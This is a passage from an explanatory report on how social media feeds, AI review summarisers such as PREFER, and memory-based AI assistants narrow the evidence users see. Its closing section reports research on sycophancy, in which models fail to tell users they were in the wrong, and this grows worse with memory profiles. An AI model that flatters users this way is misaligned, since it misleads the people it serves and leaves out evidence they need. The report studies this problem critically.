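Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. Once the algorithm has led someone to follow conservative activists, those activists' posts still appear in the chronological feed. This might also explain why removing Facebook's ranked feed had no effect, since most users had already used it for years.

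Whether the experiment could detect a shift in opinion that the algorithm had already caused depends on how fast that shift fades. Suppose the algorithm had moved its regular users by 0.12 standard deviations. If the shift fades by 2% a week after they leave, they move back by only 0.016 in seven weeks, which the experiment could easily miss. If it fades by 20% a week, they move back by 0.095, which the experiment would very probably have detected. Accounts they still follow would slow the fading. But Nyhan and colleagues note that the effects of information on opinions are often temporary, and they found no sign that newer Facebook users responded differently from long-time users. One might expect newer users to respond more if the effect levelled off with long use.

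The persistence explanation rests on comparing two groups, because nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed may simply react differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

Adding like-minded posts may also have a larger effect than removing them. Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction, because they thought it unethical to risk polarising people. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), regards the X and Meta results as complementary. He thinks X's algorithm promoted whatever attracted attention, which happened to be conservative content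 at the time, so the same design could push opinion in another direction elsewhere.

### When people see the other side

Piccardi and colleagues cite two field experiments that reached opposite results on whether showing people opposing views makes them less polarised. Levy (2021) found that more content from the other side reduced polarisation. Bail and colleagues (2018), who had people follow a Twitter bot that shared opposing views, found that polarisation increased.

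Exposure to opposing views can backfire when those views come as attacks on the viewer's own side. Much of the opposing material that TikTok showed Democratic test accounts in 2024 attacked Democrats. Someone who watches a video mocking her party doesn't hear the other side's reasons, and the hostility experiment on X suggests that such posts can make her like the other side less.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* describes a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values, and the algorithm treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts. This would be almost the reverse of a filter bubble. The evidence is observational, and the paper calls for experiments to test the explanation.

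More often, opposing views seem to have little effect. In the Facebook experiment, people saw more posts from the other side but were slightly less likely to react to each one, and they became neither more nor less polarised. On X, the algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, but their opinions hardly changed in either direction. People may also leave, as in Liu and colleagues' gun control experiment, where moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less when the suggestions were slanted than when they were balanced.

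### Knowledge, misjudgement and decisions

A narrow feed could do harm without polarising people, for example by leaving them less informed. Another experiment in the 2020 project removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. These people saw much less political news, and their knowledge of the news clearly fell, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

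*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment that removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen groups among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The removal had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Adverts probably carry less news than reshared posts, and most presidential adverts went to the parties' own supporters.

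Narrow feeds could also lead people to misjudge how common a view is. Suppose a town is evenly split over the bypass, but nine out of ten posts in a resident's feed oppose it. She may keep her own opinion but come to think that nearly everyone opposes the road. She might then say nothing at a public meeting, or be surprised when the council approves the road.

Researchers have tested the effect of narrower exposure on beliefs much less than its effect on polarisation. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which changes to the recommendations led people to watch more news and a more balanced mix of it. The changes had no detectable effect on how polarised they thought the public was, or on the accuracy of their beliefs. However, perceived polarisation is only a rough guide to whether people know how common a particular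 opinion is, such as how many of their neighbours support a bypass.

The decisions studied in the experiments were mostly political, such as voting. A vote has no agreed right answer, so even a clear change in votes wouldn't show that people had chosen badly. Researchers could test for bad choices in the car seat example by randomly giving parents a summary with or without the reports of the jamming buckle, then counting how many in each group chose that seat over a safer one.

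The political experiments are a poor guide to what such a test would find. Liu and colleagues warn that opinions may be easier to move on less prominent issues, and a faulty buckle on a particular child seat is far less prominent than most political issues. A parent who reads that the buckle jams has no party loyalty to defend, and a single believable report could be enough to make her buy a different seat.

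## How summarisers drop negative and minority evidence

A review that mentions a jamming buckle can only change what a parent buys if she learns about the problem, and many shoppers now see a summary first. Amazon and Apple's App Store both publish AI-generated summaries of customer reviews. Most review summaries are the same for every reader, so what they omit doesn't depend on the reader's profile, but they can still easily omit the buckle problem.

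### Losses without a profile

The simplest reason is lack of space. Only 20 of the car seat's 2,000 reviews mention the buckle, so a 100-word summary that gave every review equal space would have room for only one word about it.

Apple says its system uses a series of language models to extract separate points from App Store reviews, group them by theme, select the most representative ones and write a short summary. According to AppleInsider's *Apple explains how App Store reviews are summarized with AI*, the system looks for the most prominent topics and balances user sentiment. A complaint that appears in one review out of 100 is neither prominent nor representative, so a system like this could omit it while working as intended.

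Some of the most detailed measurements concern public consultations, in which officials may need a summary of hundreds of comments. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinion on each of ten questions, and language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers used the ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts on a scale from 0 to 1 how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used DeliberationJudge to test 18 language models.

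For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions per question and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans' views. All the models represented people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

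People can be wrong about how rare their views are, so the researchers also looked for opinions with unusual content. They converted each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped the opinions by stance or topic. In each group they picked the 10% that were most isolated from their neighbours, including one from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. For most models, the summaries also represented these opinions less well, by 0.03 on average for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the difference was at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap. The people with unusual opinions hardly overlapped with those who felt alone in their view, so many people had misjudged how common their view was.

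These gaps depend on scores from DeliberationJudge, which have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested as a judge. Averaging over many opinions removes most random errors but not bias. If the judge gives oddly worded opinions low scores even when a summary covers them, that bias accounts for part of the gap.

Giving the models more to read didn't help much. Quality improved until they had about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

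Summaries can also change the tone of the evidence they keep. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. Three of the models changed the sentiment of about 15% of the reviews, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, changed 34.5%. The most common change was from positive to neutral.

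But these percentages are shares of all the summaries, and product reviews tend to be positive. GPT-3.5-turbo toned down a positive review in 7.6% of the summaries and a negative one in 5.3%. If 70% of the reviews were positive and 20% negative, it toned down about 11% of the positive reviews and 27% of the negative ones.

The summaries also matched the first third of a review more closely than the rest, so they may leave out a complaint that comes after some praise. All four models are small or old by now, and newer ones may do better. One fix the researchers tested lowers the probability of words associated with negative sentiment. This might help with news interviews, whose summaries sometimes turned neutral text negative, but it could remove complaints from summaries of product reviews.

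### What a fair summary would contain

Researchers who want fairer summaries disagree about how much space to give small minorities. Some want each opinion to get space in proportion to how common it is. *REFER* (2025) describes separate prompts that have a model estimate how common each opinion is, write the summary, compare the summary with the estimates, and correct any mismatch. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that prompting with frequencies can improve the coverage of minority opinions in larger models, but works less consistently in smaller ones, which may struggle to estimate the frequencies. Even with perfect estimates, an opinion held by 1% of people would get only 1% of the text under this approach.

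An older version of the same idea uses sentiment. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, give each sentence a polarity score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and compare the averages:

distance = |polarity of summary − polarity of reviews|

On reviews of 200 Amazon products, the average distance was 0.29 for CopyCat, a 2020 summariser that tended to be too positive, and 0.17 for GPT-4. Lei and colleagues trained their own summariser with rewards for a small distance, keeping the content and writing fluently. This training reduced its distance from 0.18 to 0.15. Summaries by professional reviewers had a distance of 0.14.

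This reward could make the buckle warning even more likely to be dropped. If the 20 buckle reports have a polarity of 0 and all the other reviews have a polarity of 1, the average is 0.99. A summary with five positive sentences has a polarity of 1, so its distance from that average is only 0.01. Replacing one of the sentences with the warning lowers the summary's polarity to 0.8 and raises the distance to 0.19, so the training would favour leaving the warning out.

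*OpinioRAG* (2025) uses a measure called sentiment factuality, which checks whether a statement about an aspect matches the predominant sentiment in the reviews. If 20 reviewers reported that a buckle can jam and another 180 praised the buckle, a sentence saying that it can jam would count as an error.

Other researchers want each group to have the same chance of coverage, however small it is. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) calls this Equal Coverage. For every group k, it requires that

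P(a summary sentence covers a review | the review is in group k) = P(a summary sentence covers a review)

Suppose each car seat review is about only one thing, and the summary has one sentence each on price, looks and comfort. A randomly chosen sentence from the summary has a one in three chance of covering what a price review says, and no chance of covering what a buckle review says. Adding a sentence about the buckle makes the chance one in four for all four groups of reviews, which is perfectly fair by this measure.

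The human raters in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) used a similar principle. Software extracted a list of distinct positive and negative opinions from the reviews, so twenty reports of the same fault count as one opinion, as do 660 reviews praising the price. The raters then compared the share of positive opinions that a summary mentioned with the share of negative ones.

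Equal Coverage suits warnings better than proportional space does, but someone has to choose the groups. If the groups are verified and unverified buyers, a summary can be fair to both and still omit the buckle reports. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) has the same problem, because its method selects a small set of opinions, balanced across categories, before passing them to a language model. A random sample of 100 car seat reviews would contain no buckle report more than a third of the time. A balanced sample avoids this only if the buckle, or safety, is one of the categories.

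### How PREFER personalises a summary

Personalising a summary also means choosing whose interests it should serve. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) present a system that learns each user's interests from their ratings of earlier summaries. They developed it on Amazon reviews of beauty products.

PREFER first finds the aspects, meaning the themes that reviews discuss. It splits the reviews into about 1.3 million sentences, converts each into an embedding, and uses a clustering method called k-means to sort the embeddings into ten clusters. Each cluster is an aspect. A sentence can belong to several aspects, with shares that add up to 1 and depend on how far its embedding s is from the centre c of each cluster:

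φᵢₖ ∝ exp(−τ‖sᵢ − cₖ‖²)

Here φᵢₖ is the share of sentence i that belongs to aspect k, and a higher τ makes the shares more lopsided.

Nobody specifies the aspects in advance, so safety may not be one of them. The system sorts more than a million sentences into ten clusters, so rare warnings will probably end up in whichever large cluster has similar wording. A complaint about a rash, for example, might join sentences about skin. Some clusters are also hard for people to tell apart. In a test with film and TV reviews, participants asked to find the sentence that didn't belong succeeded 96.8% of the time when a sentence about humour was among sentences about music, but only 64.5% of the time when a general opinion was among sentences about endings.

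The user profile gives each aspect a weight w, and the weights also add up to 1. A sentence's relevance is the sum of profile weight times aspect share:

Relᵢ = Σₖ wₖφᵢₖ

If PREFER simply picked the most relevant sentences, they might all repeat the same point. It therefore uses maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998 that picks one sentence at a time and penalises similarity to the sentences already picked:

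scoreᵢ = λRelᵢ − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between i and any sentence already picked)

The first sentence selected has no penalty. Selection is greedy, so the system takes the highest-scoring sentence at each step and never goes back. A language model then turns the selected sentences into a short text. Its instructions reserve the last paragraph for minor or less common preferences, so a warning from a single reviewer may well end up there.

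The user rates the summary with a number f between 0 and 1. PREFER subtracts a baseline b, which it computes from earlier ratings, to see whether this summary did better or worse than usual. It also works out how much of the selected evidence was about each aspect, as a weighted average of the sentences' aspect shares. With αᵢ for the evidence weight of sentence i and η for the learning rate, the update is

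zₖ = Σᵢ αᵢφᵢₖ

new wₖ = wₖ exp(η(f − b)zₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(η(f − b)zⱼ)

An above-average rating multiplies every aspect's weight by a factor that is larger for aspects with more of the evidence. The division then makes the weights add up to 1 again, so aspects with little evidence lose weight even though the user liked the summary. This is a version of the feedback loop from the two-topic feed. The user gives only one rating for the whole summary, so she can't indicate that she liked it because of the warning.

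### How five good ratings remove a warning

Suppose a user's profile is 0.5 for colour, 0.3 for effectiveness and 0.2 for safety. The reviews contain two sentences about colour, one about effectiveness and one safety warning, and each sentence covers a single aspect. The summary has room for three sentences. Let λ be 0.5, and let the similarity be 0.6 between the two colour sentences and 0 between every other pair.

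The first colour sentence scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and goes in first. The effectiveness sentence scores 0.15, the warning scores 0.10, and the second colour sentence scores 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.05. So the first summary covers colour, effectiveness and safety, in that order.

PREFER can weight all selected sentences equally or give more weight to those it picked earlier. Suppose the evidence weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the user likes each summary enough that η(f − b) is always 0.5. Before the division, each good rating multiplies the weight for colour by e^0.3 (about 1.35), for effectiveness by e^0.15 (about 1.16), and for safety by e^0.05 (about 1.05).

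| Liked summaries so far | Profile (colour, effectiveness, safety) | Score of second colour sentence | Score of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | −0.050 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.59, 0.26, 0.14 | −0.004 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.72, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

The sixth summary has two sentences about colour and no warning, even though the user never rejected the warning and all five summaries she liked included it.

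This is lock-in, and it gets worse if she also likes the next summaries. The warning now has none of the evidence, so safety's weight drops faster. After seven good ratings, the second colour sentence also beats the one about effectiveness. If the reviews contained a third colour sentence, as similar to the first two as they are to each other, the whole summary would be about colour. MMR counts only the highest similarity, so it would penalise the third sentence no more than the second. Roy and colleagues' original objective adds up the similarities, which would keep out the third colour sentence but still let the second displace the warning.

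If she rated the sixth summary as badly as she had rated the others well, the weight for colour would fall to 0.66 and the warning would return in the seventh. But she has little reason to give a summary about colour a bad rating when she doesn't know what it left out.

Several details of PREFER can slow this down or prevent it. Its baseline follows the user's ratings instead of staying fixed as in the example, so the ratings of a user who is always pleased soon stop changing her profile. Suppose the learning rate is 1, the baseline starts at 0.5, and she rates every summary 1. If the baseline moves 20% of the way towards each new rating, removing the warning takes ten good ratings instead of five. If it moves 30% of the way, the warning is never removed. PREFER's learning rate also shrinks over time.

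The evidence weights matter even more. If all three sentences had equal weight, a good rating would multiply all three aspects by the same factor and leave the profile unchanged. The warning disappears in the example because the system ranks colour first and then attributes most of the good rating to it. When Roy and colleagues simulated equal weights, the usefulness of the selected evidence hardly changed, so that result alone would give a designer no reason to prefer them.

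Roy and colleagues also prove a limit on PREFER's regret, which compares the learned profile with the user's true one. For each summary that the system showed, a profile has a loss:

loss = −(f − b) Σₖ wₖzₖ

If tastes are stable and the settings are suitable, the limit on average regret shrinks towards zero over time, but low regret doesn't mean that the learned profile is accurate. Suppose the starting profile in the example was exactly right. For the first five summaries, Σₖ wₖzₖ is 0.41 with that profile but 0.50 with the profile learned from five good ratings, so the learned profile has the lower loss even though it is wrong. The paper acknowledges that regret can be negative, and that the proof doesn't guarantee that the system finds a user's true preferences or selects the best evidence.

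### What happens when tastes change

Roy and colleagues tested PREFER on a simulated user whose interest gradually shifted from one aspect to another. They compared the greedy selection with a randomised version, which picks each sentence with probability proportional to exp(β × score). The system starts with a low β, which makes the choice nearly random, and raises it as it learns more about the user.

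Both versions did worse while the user's interests were changing. Afterwards, the randomised version recovered in both its profile and the evidence it selected. The greedy version recovered less, especially in the evidence. Roy and colleagues suggest this is due to evidence-selection lock-in, in which the system keeps selecting evidence that fits the old profile and so learns little about the new interest.

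The difference between the randomised and greedy versions may depend on the number of aspects. With ten aspects and stable tastes, learning from feedback improved alignment by 0.30 in the randomised version but by only 0.001 in the greedy one. With five or 15 aspects, the greedy version improved by 0.19. The test with changing tastes seems to have used ten aspects, so greedy selection may cope better with a different number.

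In the three-aspect example, randomness would help keep the warning in the summary, but only because there are so few sentences to choose from. With β at 10, the warning has a 46% chance of being chosen over the second colour sentence for the last place. If there were 99 colour sentences with the same score as that one, the warning's chance would be less than 1%.

### What the evaluation rewards

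PREFER does well on the measures Roy and colleagues chose. It scored 0.742 for alignment with users' preferences, compared with 0.513 for generic selection. In a user study, the 61 participants preferred the summary that matched the stated preferences 69.9% of the time.

The gains from learning were smaller when the feedback came from outside the system. When a different embedding model judged the evidence, learning from feedback improved usefulness by only 0.0036 on average. In another test, the language model GPT-5-mini played users with five personas and rated summaries for satisfaction, faithfulness and usefulness for a decision. Learning improved the results for all five personas, by at most 0.027 in the last quarter of the rounds.

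None of these measures counts omitted warnings. GPT-5-mini received the summaries and the evidence behind them, so it could hardly have detected a warning that PREFER hadn't selected. Alignment, which the paper measures partly by the cosine similarity between the profile and the evidence, can even improve when a warning is dropped. For the profile (0.72, 0.20, 0.08), the similarity is 0.981 with the warning in third place and 0.985 when the second colour sentence replaces it.

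An appendix on broader impacts in the May 2026 version of the paper warns that a system that adapts to feedback may keep emphasising what fits the user's profile and suppress negative experiences, safety concerns and minority opinions. It calls this "over-personalization and evidence narrowing", and proposes showing users the evidence, requiring diversity and letting users reset their profiles. It also warns that sellers could use personalised summaries to persuade people, and recommends monitoring whether safety-related evidence is systematically missing, which the paper's experiments don't do.

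### Four summaries of a washcloth

In one of the paper's examples, PREFER summarised the same reviews of a Japanese nylon washcloth for four different profiles, so readers can check the summaries for missing warnings.

| Profile | Main content | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and presentation | Bright colours, packaging suitable for gifts | None |
| Exfoliation | Smoother skin, help with rough texture | May be too rough for the face and other sensitive areas |
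| Half colour, half exfoliation | Colours, size, fast drying, rough texture | None |
| All aspects equal | Body scrubbing, shaving preparation, reaching the back | Use a suitable soap to avoid clogged follicles |

Someone who likes the colours may well use the cloth on her face, but nothing in her summary suggests that this could be a problem. The mixed profile's summary is more surprising, because half of that profile's weight is on exfoliation. It describes the rough texture only as something buyers expect.

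The generic summary, which weighted all aspects equally, also left out the caution about the face. Only the user with a strong interest in exfoliation received it, so here personalisation revealed a warning that the generic summary had missed. A single product with one summary per profile can't show whether personalisation more often hides such warnings or reveals them.

### The case for personalised summaries

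Every short summary leaves out most of the evidence, and a generic one tends to leave out whatever few people mention. The washcloth example suggests that this is the best argument for personalisation. A left-handed buyer of scissors, for instance, wants the one review by another left-handed person. In the three-aspect example, a user with a profile of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would see the safety warning first, however few reviewers had mentioned it, because relevance in PREFER doesn't depend on how common a point is. Personalisation can therefore keep minority evidence in a summary if the user has already shown an interest in it and the system has an aspect that captures it.

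Users also seem to like personalised reviews. Mufti, Hammad and Rahman (2026), in *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization*, had 70 students read phone accessory reviews in three forms: a list in random order, a list ranked for their own preferences, and a personalised summary of the top-ranked reviews. The order of the three forms varied, and the students didn't know which was which. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 2.73 for the random list and 3.91 for the ranked one, and confidence in the decision rose from 2.68 to 3.88. The students rated the summary higher than the random list on every question, and higher than the ranked list for confidence and ease of finding information. They took 35 seconds to read the summary, compared with 46 for the ranked list and 59 for the random one.

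A busy parent who would give up after three random reviews may learn more from a summary that covers what she asked about. Personalised summaries can also include criticism. Mufti and colleagues instructed the language model to mention weaknesses as well as strengths, and their sample summary of a screen protector mentions slightly sharp edges and a report of reduced touch sensitivity.

However, the study had no generic summary for comparison, so the personalised summary may have done better than the lists because it was a summary rather than because it was personalised. A random list is also easy for any ranking to beat. Nor does confidence guarantee a good decision, since a parent who hasn't heard about the buckle may be more confident than one who has.

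The share of students who said they would buy the product was 31% after the random list, 59% after the ranked list and 76% after the summary. This could mean that they found what they needed. It could also mean that they saw fewer reasons not to buy, because the ranking favours reviews whose sentiment matches the user's own:

score = 0.6 × (share of the user's aspects that the review covers) + 0.4 × (1 − |user's average sentiment − review's sentiment|)

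In the paper's examples, a glowing review of a fast charger has a sentiment score of 0.998 and a complaint about a flimsy cover has 0.592. For a user whose own average is 0.9, the complaint ranks about 0.08 points below the praise on sentiment alone. If the user has five preferred aspects, covering one more of them adds 0.12 points, so the penalty cancels about two-thirds of that gain. For users who usually write critical reviews, the same rule moves complaints up the list. Two users who care about the same features could therefore see different evidence about whether a charger overheats if one usually writes positive reviews and the other critical ones.

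## AI assistants that remember the user

A review summariser like PREFER learns about a reader only from her ratings. An AI assistant can learn much more, because people tell it about their work, health, families and plans. Its memory consists of facts or summaries from past conversations, which it stores and uses in later answers. If a parent once said she loves bright colours, her assistant may bring them up months later when she asks which car seat to buy, and have less room to mention that a buckle jams.

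### What ChatGPT saves

OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats. If a user once said she likes Thai food, ChatGPT may take this into account when she asks what to have for lunch.

Users rarely ask an assistant to remember something. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 ChatGPT users who requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them. It saves each memory through an internal tool called "bio", so the researchers could trace every memory back to the message that triggered it. Only 84 of these messages (4%) contained a request with a word such as "remember" or "save", and ChatGPT created the other 96% of the memories unasked.

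A keyword search misses requests like "from now on, answer in French", so the true share of memories that users requested may be somewhat higher. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search allowed for misspellings and covered several languages, and it still classed over 95% of memories as automatic.

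Most memories in the first study were accurate. The language model GPT-4o compared them with the users' histories and classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably right, but it's the same kind of inference as treating a click as a sign of taste. An accurate memory can also stop being useful. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a permanent trait.

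In 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version of a background process in ChatGPT that combines many conversations into an up-to-date picture of the user. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can read and correct a summary of that picture. However, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

OpenAI evaluates memory on three goals: carrying useful context forward, following preferences, and staying current. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. None of the three goals covers whether an answer leaves out something the user needed, and a system that follows preferences more closely might leave out more of what the user needs.

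### How a memory enters an answer

The system uses a memory by adding the stored text to the prompt, so the model reads it with the user's question and doesn't need retraining. A short profile can go into every prompt. For a longer history, a common method converts the question and each stored passage into embeddings, calculates how similar each passage is to the question, and adds only the closest few. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's help pages did not explain how ChatGPT selects from past chats.

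Stored text that is similar to a user's request isn't always relevant to it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. The preference and the request both concern audio, so the system retrieves the preference, and the model may recommend fast tracks.

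Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory systems retrieved memories even for completely unrelated questions. After adjusting for length, the models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as they gave the question. Attention is the weight a model gives to each piece of text while it writes, and it is only a rough guide to what determines the answer.

A recommender chooses from a pool of existing items, so an auditor can in principle check what it rejected. An assistant writes its answer from scratch, so researchers have to decide what the answer could have contained before they can measure what is missing.

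### PRISK: one question, four conditions

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISK, a test that does this for 13 models. Each simulated user has a profile with ten attributes, including age, gender, profession, health and a stated preference. Some profiles come from Reddit posts and others are synthetic. Each user also has a history of synthetic conversations on the subject of the question that don't help answer it.

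Every model answers under four conditions: with no personal context, with the profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. In the two conditions with retrieved memories, the system first decides whether the question requires them and, if so, adds the three closest passages.

To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice, such as common ways to earn a side income. For each request, they pooled the distinct options from all the answers into a set V. A language model then judged which of these would be useful to each persona, which gives a smaller set A. If C is the set of options in the personalised answers and C₀ the set in the answers without personal context, then

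coverage rate = |C| / |V|

useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

relative coverage = |C| / |C₀|

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to a persona contained 10 of 39 possible options (26% coverage) and nine of the 23 options useful to that persona (39% recall). Without the profile, the model had given 12 options, so relative coverage was 83%.

The table shows useful-item recall for four of the models and the average for all 13.

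| Model | No personal context | Profile | Retrieved memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 34.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.5% | 46.9% | 85.1% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% | 40.1% | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
| Average of 13 models | 81.3% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 39.6% |

Recall fell for every model with either kind of context, and the profile had the larger effect on average. This may be because the profile is always in the prompt, whereas the system can treat a question as needing no memories.

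PRISK also tests whether some groups miss more useful options than others. An option counts as excluded for a user if it is useful to her but missing from the answers she receives. An option's attribute exclusion rate is the share of users with an attribute for whom it is excluded, minus the share among everyone else. For example, if consulting is excluded for 8 of 10 users in poor health and 12 of 40 others, the rate is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

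For the side-income question, the models steered young personas towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards crafts and freelance photography. They were less likely to suggest consulting to personas in poor health. These patterns look like stereotypes, but they come from one question with 42 options. At the usual 5% significance level, about two options per attribute could appear significant by chance. Wang and colleagues also interpret the exclusion rate as causal, although age, education and profession are correlated in the profiles, so a difference by age may be due to profession.

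### When a shorter list is better advice

A person who asks for help with stress may prefer five good suggestions to 13, but PRISK's recall measure doesn't account for that preference. In one of the paper's examples, all 13 options counted as useful to each of the five personas shown, so an answer with just the best five would have had a recall of 38%.

Human raters found the answers only slightly less useful when options were missing. On a scale from 1 to 5, average usefulness was 4.6 without personal context, 4.5 with a profile and 4.3 with both. This supports the case for shorter lists, although the raters may not have noticed what was missing. Recall, like entropy, gives every option equal weight, so leaving out the buckle lowers recall no more than leaving out a choice of colours.

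The size of the drop in recall is also uncertain. When Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a sample of the results, the profile lowered recall by only 5.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 points in the main results. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 62.5% with a profile and three retrieved memories, but the main results give 30.6% for the same setting. These figures are hard to reconcile. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, since recall fell for all 13 models.

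Real memories are also less tidy than PRISK's profiles, which each have all ten attributes filled in. The 65 people in the ChatGPT study had about 32 saved memories each, picked up from whatever they had discussed. The companies have since released newer models, which may use personal context more selectively.

A simple remedy is a self-reflection prompt, which has the model consider whether it needs the profile and memories before it answers. This worked well against irrelevant personal remarks, such as comparing economic output to crime statistics for a retired police officer. On that measure, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6% to 91%. But GPT-5.4-mini's useful-item recall rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, against 86.5% without personal context, so the prompt recovered about an eighth of the recall lost when personal context was added. A model can easily stop mentioning a user's former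 job, but the profile may still influence which options it suggests.

### Which preferences to ignore

Sometimes a preference should narrow the answer, as when a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas. RPEval, the test by Feng and colleagues, allows for this by labelling each pair of preference and question according to whether the assistant should ignore the preference, let it support a broader answer, or let it dominate. One of the test's error types, "filter bubble", covers cases where the assistant let a preference dominate when it should have ignored it or used it only as support.

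When the right choice was to ignore a single preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The results for the first three models fit that conclusion, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, scored lowest.

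Their remedy has the model consider how the user would have phrased her request if she had wanted the preference applied:

P(intent | memory, question) ∝ P(question | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose an assistant remembers that a user likes strong rhythms, which suggests an 80% chance that she wants rhythmic music and a 20% chance that she wants calm music. She would ask for "something to help me sleep" only 5% of the time if she wanted rhythmic music, but 60% of the time if she wanted calm music. When she makes that request, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for rhythmic music and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for calm music, so the chance that she wants calm music is 0.12 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 75%. In tests, this method fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases that Feng and colleagues had collected from a large commercial assistant.

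OP-Bench tests for a different kind of narrowing, in which a user gets similar answers to different questions. For example, an assistant that remembers a user likes hiking may suggest it when she asks about holidays, exercise and making friends. The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 simulated users, and about half of them test repetition. Hu and colleagues measure variety by converting the answers to a set of related questions into embeddings and subtracting their average similarity from 1. For GPT-4o-mini, this score fell from 72% without memory to between 54% and 63% with the four memory systems tested.

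Across all of OP-Bench, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. Part of this drop is inevitable, because a model with no memory can't bring up irrelevant memories and so scores almost perfectly on the part of the test that checks for them. Adding a step to filter or compress the memories improved scores by up to 20%, but the methods with the largest gains often made the assistant worse at using memories when it should.

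### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. It can narrow the evidence the user sees even when an answer is long, because the model may leave out points that count against the user's view.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the storyteller was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

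Without context, this happened in 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, 36% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 73% of GPT 4.1 Mini's. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised these rates by about 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. The full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may matter more than what the model knows about the user. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the full conversations.

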